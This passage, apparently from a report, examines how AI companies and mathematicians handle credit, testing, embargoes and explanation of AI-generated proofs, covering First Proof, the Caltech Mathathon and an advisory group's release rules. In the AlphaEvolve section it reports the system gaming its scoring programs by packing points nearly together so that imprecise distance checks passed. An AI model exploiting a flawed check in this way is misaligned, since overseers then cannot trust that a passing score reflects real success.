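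A public register would have a serious drawback in mathematics, because it would tell rivals where to look. The company could avoid this by publishing only a fingerprint of its plan:

c = H(plan, r).

Here H is a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short code, and r is a long random number that the company keeps secret. Outsiders cannot work out the plan from c, and the company cannot practically find a different plan that gives the same code. Once the company publishes the plan and r, anyone can recompute c and confirm that the plan has not changed.

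A company could register 50 plans and reveal only the one that went well, so the register would have to show how many plans each company had filed and require it to open all of them by a fixed date. Even then, a company could run a secret trial first and register only the problems that its model had already solved. Outside testers could prevent that by running the model themselves, as First Proof does, but a company with an unreleased model would have to give them access to it.

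Publishing failures and costs is simpler to arrange, and OpenAI did part of this in October. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each of the 372 reported results cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. If each of the 4,000 or so attempts cost the same, the whole effort cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each of the 234 or so results that OpenAI counted as full solutions. The true cost per solution could be well outside this range, because OpenAI has not said what the unsuccessful attempts cost. Reports also need updating, since OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others within four days of the release.

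Publishing complete records of failures could itself start a race to finish a proof, because a long failed attempt may contain a useful idea. A company could publish the totals immediately and hold back the details, but outsiders would then have less to check.

| Approach | Contamination risk | Cost | Reuse | Effect on priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof | Low until the answers are public | About 30 specialists per round | Only for practice after publication | Little, since contributors already have proofs |
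| Hidden recent results | Low until a model trains on the paper | Low with model judges, high with large experiments | Only with models that have not seen the paper | None |
| A model trained up to 1911 | Later knowledge may leak into old texts | Very high, since it needs a new model | Possible with other discoveries | None |
| "Analysis-required" label | As for any open problem | Experts must judge the analysis | None once a good analysis exists | Less reward for a bare first proof |
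| Grading exposition, methods or usefulness | Depends on the questions | High, since experts must read closely | The criteria, but not the answers | Credit for more than being first |
| Open problems offered by consent | Low until someone publishes a solution | Low, apart from keeping the list | None once solved | The proposer accepts the risk, but others may lose out |
| Registration of attempts | Unchanged | Low | Works with any test | A public plan alerts rivals, a sealed one does not |
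| Publication of failures and costs | Failed attempts may help later models | Low | Works with any test | Details may start new races |

A company can take part in a careful test and still race for open problems. First Proof ran GPT-6 Astra and the other systems between 2 and 5 October, and OpenAI released its 722 papers on 6 October.

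## Joint projects and agreed rules

AI companies also work with mathematicians directly, and these projects tend to go wrong when the two sides don't agree on terms until somebody has a result. They need to decide beforehand who chooses the problem, who can use the model, who writes the paper, whose names go on it and who may publish first. If one of the mathematicians works for a rival company, they also need to agree on how to handle that.

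### AlphaEvolve

In November 2025, Tao (2025) announced *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, a paper he wrote with Bogdan Georgiev and Adam Zsolt Wagner of Google DeepMind and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University. They tried the AlphaEvolve system on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory.

AlphaEvolve works on problems whose answer is an object that a computer can score, such as an arrangement of points. It starts with a simple program that produces such an object. A language model proposes changes to the program, AlphaEvolve runs the altered versions and scores their output, and the best versions go into the next round. It matched the best known answer for most of the 67 problems and improved on it for several. In some cases it also turned answers for particular sizes into a formula for every size.

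People had to put a lot of work into the scoring programs because AlphaEvolve exploited any weakness in them. In an example from Tao's blog, one problem required certain distances between points to be exactly equal, but the scoring program accepted distances that agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place, where the differences between the distances were too small for the program to detect.

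Some of the output was more useful for suggesting ideas than for solving problems. Tao wrote a separate paper on Nikodym sets, which contain, for every point in a finite space, all the other points on some line through it. He proved the theorems himself but said that the first ideas for the construction came from AlphaEvolve and another Google system, Deep Think.

The four authors chose the problems, Google supplied the system, and all four put their names on one paper. Neither of the outside mathematicians worked for a rival, and the paper's value lay in the whole collection of results, so nobody had much reason to rush to publish a single result. But few mathematicians have Tao's bargaining power, and most readers could not run AlphaEvolve themselves when the paper appeared.

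### Funding and free access

A week earlier, Google had launched its AI for Math Initiative, which gives five institutions money and access to its models. They are Imperial College London, the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques near Paris, the Simons Institute in Berkeley and the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research in India. Kohli and Rives, who announced the initiative, said the partners would identify problems "ripe for AI-driven insights" and build tools for working on them.

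The partners therefore have a say in the choice of problems, but the stated aim favours problems that suit the tools. The announcement contains no rules about authorship or who may publish first. The initiative's achievements are also hard to judge, because a mathematician at one of the five institutions might have proved the same theorem without it, using a model that anyone can buy.

When OpenAI announced ten results in August, it also mentioned a scheme that gives 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models. According to the IMO's *OpenAI to offer ChatGPT Pro for Gold medal and Mirzakhani award winners*, the company offered a year of ChatGPT Pro to the top competitors at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Free access has an advantage over a joint project because mathematicians choose their own problems and sign their own papers.

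The data terms of an access scheme matter as much as its price. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the Navier–Stokes dispute raises a "core trust question" about whether researchers can safely use the companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. An access scheme could settle this with a clause that excludes users' work from training unless they opt in.

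### The record of AI contributions to Erdős problems

Mathematicians who use AI on Thomas Bloom's list of Erdős problems work under much looser arrangements. Anyone can choose a problem, try any model and post the result, and specialists who follow the site often check it. Tao keeps a public wiki page that records what AI contributed to each problem. It separates full solutions from partial ones, and solutions that appear to be new from those later found in older papers. It also lists work in which AI searched the literature, formalized an existing proof in Lean or collaborated with people.

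These categories would have prevented the mistake OpenAI's staff made in October 2025, when they presented literature search results as new solutions. They also show whether a person or a model had the idea, which an author line often doesn't show. Tao warns against using the page as a ranking, partly because people seldom report failed attempts.

The record describes contributions only after they have happened, so it can't prevent two people from working on the same problem. It also depends on users admitting what the model did. But it costs almost nothing to run, and companies and amateurs get the same treatment.

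### The Caltech Mathathon

In August 2026, Caiman Moreno-Earle, a 19-year-old student at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), suggested to some friends that they lock themselves in a basement with AI for 40 hours and try to solve open problems. They asked Anthropic for $1 million in computing credits but expected an offer of about $50,000. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic agreed to the full amount and that OpenAI soon matched it.

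On the event's first website, Caltech Mathathon (2026), the students invited 100 teams to "solve open conjectures and build new mathematical theories". Each team would defend its results before leading mathematicians, who would assess how well the team understood those results. The students planned to award prizes at the event for promising and well-explained work, and more prizes later, after other mathematicians had time to check the work.

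Tasmin Chu, a Caltech graduate student, drafted the *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, which called on the students to suspend the event. The signatories, who included the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, objected that undergraduates might be unable to check what they produced and did not have to post it on arXiv. They argued that other mathematicians would have to check the work without pay, and that anyone already close to one of the results might have to abandon a project. They also worried that taking part could damage the students' reputations.

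The students had paid more attention to understanding than the signatories suggested, since they had planned for each team to defend its work. But 40 hours is very little time to solve a problem and learn to explain the solution. The signatories were also right that the budget, about $20,000 a team, was not a model for ordinary research. At $20,000 each, credits for the 100,000 people in OpenAI's access scheme would cost $2 billion. Their weakest objection was to the website's suggestion that AI could solve conjectures faster than people, which they called "empirically dubious". The letter came out on 9 September, the day after OpenAI published a Navier–Stokes proof that its agents had found in 88 hours.

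OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship on 10 September. According to ifeng's *OpenAI退出数学活动赞助，此前被批抢功制造“垃圾数学”* (2026), which follows a Business Insider report, OpenAI's Dan Roberts acknowledged that AI's rapid progress in mathematics was disruptive and said the company wanted more contact with mathematicians. The organisers replied to the letter the same day. They wrote that they had not meant to cause such a row and wanted to keep young people hopeful and enthusiastic about mathematics at a confusing time.

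By then Tao and Sergei Gukov, a professor at Caltech, had got the organisers and some of the signatories talking. Mayla Ward, a graduate student who had signed the letter, suggested that the teams look for new proofs of old results. Anthropic and the organisers then agreed to stop working together. The Society for Artificial Intelligence Research, a nonprofit that Tao leads, and XTX Markets, an algorithmic trading firm, took over the funding and logistics. The two sides announced the new format together on Tao's blog in late September.

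| | Original plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Solve open conjectures and build new theories | Find new proofs of old results |
| Main backers | Anthropic and OpenAI | The Society for Artificial Intelligence Research and XTX Markets |
| Time | 40 hours | 40 hours, then two months of writing and revision for some teams |
| Help with explanation | Questions from leading mathematicians | Mentors during the two months |
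| Risk of scooping | High | Low, because the theorems already have proofs |

Brian Zhao, one of the organisers, has looked for existing proofs that are long and hard to understand. One is Walter Feit and John Thompson's proof that every finite group with an odd number of elements is "solvable", meaning that one can build it from simple cyclic pieces. The proof fills an entire 1963 issue of the *Pacific Journal of Mathematics*, more than 250 pages. A shorter proof would be welcome and would take nothing from anyone's current research.

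Tao told Quanta that the two sides disagreed less than early reports had suggested. Zhao still saw a big divide, noting that about 2,000 mathematicians had signed the letter while 2,000 people had applied to take part or judge. The organisers scheduled the revised event for mid-November, so the two months of writing run into January 2027, and it is too early to judge the proofs. The two sides reached agreement by changing the task. A student event could do this easily, but a company that wants to show its model can solve open problems would find such a change much harder to accept.

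### When a collaborator works for a rival

In the Navier–Stokes dispute, OpenAI offered Tristan Buckmaster the lead on a paper about its own proof but did not want Levent Alpöge of Anthropic as an author. Buckmaster and Alpöge continued to collaborate. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that on 20 November they announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's. It attracted little notice because Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day.

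OpenAI had a legitimate reason to be careful, since a competitor's employee might learn how its unreleased model worked. But it could have withheld the model from Alpöge without deciding who deserved credit for the mathematics. Harvard CMSA, which came out of a meeting of mathematicians at Harvard in October, recommends that large groups consider listing each participant's role, such as investigation, validation or writing, as laboratory sciences do. A competitor's employee could then be listed for the work they had done, even if the company refused them access to its model.

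Such terms are easier to agree on before anyone has a proof. On 3 September, neither OpenAI nor Buckmaster knew who would finish first, so both would have had a reason to accept a rule that treated the slower side fairly. Three days later, OpenAI had a verified proof of the more famous theorem, and every proposal looked like a favour or a threat.

### Advice to OpenAI

By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, its new model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems besides Navier–Stokes, at a pace that surprised the company's mathematicians.

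OpenAI approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. They agreed with the company to form an independent group instead and invited others to join, according to AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The nine members include Timothy Gowers, Ravi Vakil and the physicist Edward Witten. They are unpaid, publish their advice and have no power over any company's decisions. Melanie Matchett Wood, another member, told The Harvard Crimson that the group would advise any AI company that needed it (*Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards*, 2026).

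In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, the Fields medallist Martin Hairer (2026) admitted that companies could ignore the group and would probably use its statements for publicity. He joined anyway because he did not see how mathematicians could complain about the companies' behaviour if they refused to say how to do better. Jérôme Buzzi replied in a comment that companies could easily have hired mathematicians to teach them academic standards if they had been interested "in the slightest". He thought it would be better for mathematicians to organise themselves.

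The group asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like, received more than 600 replies, and published its recommendations on 29 September as AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). It first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use, but assumes in the rest of the text that they will carry on. If somebody fully understands a paper, they should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as mathematicians normally do. If nobody understands it, the company should take on further duties, including paying for others to work it out.

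OpenAI released its 722 papers a week later. The table compares that release with some of the recommendations.

| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's release of 6 October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | OpenAI did not stop |
| Search for related ideas and cite them | Critics found many gaps in attribution |
| Write in the normal style of a mathematical paper | Frank Calegari called the writing atrocious |
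| Use a repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI used its own |
| Publish the prompts and summarised reasoning for every result | OpenAI did so for ten results |
| Put proofs into Lean as far as possible | OpenAI supplied Lean code for some 290 theorems |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | OpenAI gave the number it had attempted |

A week is not long to rewrite hundreds of papers, and OpenAI disclosed more than it had in August. But it could easily have published the remaining prompts or chosen an independent repository. The Association for Human Mathematics complained that OpenAI had claimed legitimacy from the advisory group while ignoring the group's central premise. This is a fair objection to further tests on private models. It is less clear what OpenAI should have done with the results it already had, since the group also wanted companies to release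 significant results as soon as possible.

Matteo Capucci (2026) highlighted another part of the advice, that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to their strongest models. OpenAI's scheme for 100,000 academics covers its best ChatGPT models, but not the internal model that produced the October papers. Equal access would have let Buckmaster and Alpöge compete with OpenAI on much the same terms, provided they could also have afforded thousands of agents.

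Alpöge's Riemann proof in November exposed a gap in the recommendations, which do not cover what an employer owes when an employee uses its model and publishes the result alone. The AHM (2026) protested that nobody could reasonably claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that it was correct. Several independent checkers answered the objection about correctness the next day. The complaint about responsibility is stronger, because Alpöge could not have explained every step. The advisory group wants companies to ensure that such proofs come to be understood, but Alpöge says that the decision to release this one was his own.

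### How cryptographers handle new attacks

Anthropic took more care over some results in lattice cryptography, which protects information with hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions. An internal Claude model found the results, and Anthropic published them in four papers on 30 November. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems, and the fourth gives a new attack for quantum computers.

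The attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows roughly like 2 to the power (log n)ᶜ for some constant c, where n is the size of the problem. With n = 1,000, c = 2 and logarithms to base 2, that is about 10³⁰ steps, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for a method that needs 2ⁿ steps. These figures illustrate the difference in growth rates but do not show whether anyone can break a real system.

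The Cryptography Incident Review Group, an outside panel of cryptographers, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, two American standards designed to resist quantum computers. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards. It published its assessment by the end of November, so its members had probably seen the work before Anthropic released it.

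On 5 December, three months after their public quarrel over Navier–Stokes, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). Each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the American government first, and they are withholding the methods and the names of the affected algorithms.

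| Practice | Purpose in cryptography | Use in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Gives people time to protect their systems | Could give people time to finish and write up their own work |
| Expert review | Establishes whether an attack threatens systems in use | Could establish what is new, who deserves credit and which ideas matter |
| Coordinated release | Gives users the same advice at the same time | Could share credit and remove the rush to be first |
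| Withholding the method | Stops criminals from using it | Leaves people working on solved problems without protecting anyone |

Expert review is the easiest practice to copy. A mathematical panel could publish a short assessment with each important result, as the nine mathematicians did for the unit distance conjecture in May. Its job would be harder than the cryptographers' in one respect, because it would have to search many fields to judge who deserves credit, while they could concentrate on whether particular systems were safe.

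Advance notice transfers less well to open problems. Someone who finds a flaw in a cryptographic standard usually knows whom to tell, because somebody is responsible for the standard, but nobody is responsible for an open problem. Delaying publication is also easy to justify when criminals might use the flaw to read people's messages. Publishing a theorem about distances between points poses no comparable danger, so a company would be delaying only out of fairness, and its rivals would have much less reason to wait with it.

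### Asking people before publishing

A company could try to avoid scooping people by asking whether anyone is working on a problem. But asking publicly would tell its rivals where to look, and asking privately can seem like an attempt to get information, as Buckmaster found when someone at OpenAI asked for details of his work while the company's agents were already running.

A neutral body such as a mathematical society could avoid much of this difficulty by holding drafts in confidence. Anyone who had made serious progress on a problem would deposit a dated draft, and a company would consult the body only after finding its own proof. If somebody had deposited a draft on the same problem, the body would tell both sides, and they would have a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to write up their work and publish together. Because the company would already have a proof, learning that somebody else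 was making progress could not help it find one. Requiring a draft would also stop people from reserving every problem they had ever thought about.

Mathematicians would have to trust the body with valuable secrets, and many might prefer not to. The arrangement would also favour people who knew about it. Consulting only famous specialists would be worse, since a company that did so would never find an outsider like Wouter van Doorn. But the body might find a first-year doctoral student nearly as hard to reach, and the student may not think a half-finished argument is worth depositing.

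The drafts would protect people only against companies that had agreed to the rule. Suppose a company waits 60 days to publish its solution while two rivals work on the same problem, each needing 60 days on average to solve it. If neither rival has signed, the chance that at least one publishes first is 1 − e⁻², or about 86%. If one has signed and respects the company's earlier date, the chance falls only to 63%, and if both have, it falls to zero. A company therefore gains most when the last rival signs, and has little reason to sign first. Individual mathematicians using commercial models might never sign.

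Companies would accept a shorter wait more readily. With one rival outside the agreement, a seven-day wait would carry a risk of about 11%. A week is enough time for a student to post a finished draft, but not to finish a proof.

### What a delay costs everyone else

An embargo also conflicts with the advisory group's request for prompt release. Suppose a company keeps its solutions to 100 problems secret while, for each problem, two people spend half their time trying to solve it. Together they would do 100 person-days of work on solved problems every day. OpenAI released its papers 15 days after it announced more than 100 solutions, and on these invented figures that delay would amount to about four person-years of work. A six-month embargo would raise the total to 50. Some of that work would still be valuable, since people might find different proofs, but they would presumably like to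 know that a solution exists.

OpenAI's September announcement did not help mathematicians much, because it reported many results without details. They knew that some of their problems had probably been solved, but not which ones. If a company has to hold back its proofs for a few days, it could at least publish the list of problems. Rivals would then race to solve them too, unless an agreement let the company establish priority with a dated deposit.

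Delaying a result can also delay the work that builds on it. A two-month embargo on the unit distance disproof would have postponed the results that soon followed from it, even though nobody else appears to have been close to disproving the conjecture in May. It makes more sense to delay a result only when somebody has deposited a draft, and to release all others immediately.

Departments could reduce the need for embargoes by penalizing mathematicians less for coming second. Harvard CMSA recommends that departments value independent proofs and partial progress even when AI-generated work overlaps with them. Authors would also cite the account of a theorem that readers would find most useful, so a good explanation could earn more citations than the original proof. Departments might also let job applicants omit their future research plans for now, so that they don't have to reveal what they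 hope to prove next.

On 5 September, Tao (2026) proposed on the social network Mastodon that AI companies compete to be the first to announce a new mathematical insight instead of a solution. A company that was not the first to prove a theorem could still win by explaining it. The difficulty is that only specialists can tell whether an insight is new, whereas almost anyone can recognise the solution of a famous problem.

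### Paying for explanations

The advisory group wants companies to pay for the work that their unexplained proofs create, in proportion to the importance and complexity of the results. It also wants existing nonprofit institutions to decide who gets the money. Otherwise a company could pay people to explain only its most flattering results.

Explaining the proofs could cost much more than finding them. If a mathematician earning $100,000 a year needed six months to explain each of the roughly 234 full solutions in OpenAI's October release, the total would be $11.7 million. That is three to about 30 times the computing cost, based on Leech and colleagues' rough figures. These are guesses, and AI could make the explanations cheaper. But a company that had to budget for explanations from the start might release fewer results and choose them more carefully.

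No company appears to have promised to pay on this scale since September, and none appears to have accepted an embargo or agreed to consult people before it publishes. OpenAI has sought advice and disclosed more about its October results, and it left the Mathathon when mathematicians objected. It could reverse these changes in conduct before its next release.

A department or institute that relies on a company's money may hesitate to criticise the company, even if nobody asks it to keep quiet. OpenAI and IPAM, a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, organised a day of talks called *Accelerating Math and Theoretical Physics with AI* (2026), which presented AI as a way to solve the hardest scientific problems faster. OpenAI also sponsors the association behind the International Mathematical Olympiad.

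The advisory group has taken care to stay independent of the AI industry, but it is not entirely separate from it. The group gets legal, technical and communications support from the Institute for Advanced Study, which receives money from Google's AI for Math Initiative. Hairer says that nobody outside the group takes part in its conversations and that members have signed nothing that limits their public statements beyond ordinary confidentiality. The group first asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models, a request that an adviser captured by the industry would be unlikely to make. Scientific American points out that independent funding can help mathematicians keep a say in how their field develops. The Mathathon found independent funding when it gave up $2 million in company credits.

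Some critics think mathematicians should not be negotiating these terms at all. The Substack writer tasmin, in *Mathematicians need to act*, argues that they are "surrendering in advance" to companies building a world they do not want to live in. Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the declaration's recommendations protect the culture of mathematics more than its values. He thinks mathematicians should develop new ways to recognise human contributions. His criticism applies better to embargoes, which preserve the custom of rewarding whoever is first, than to paying for explanations, because a readable proof is useful whether or not anyone still cares who found the original.
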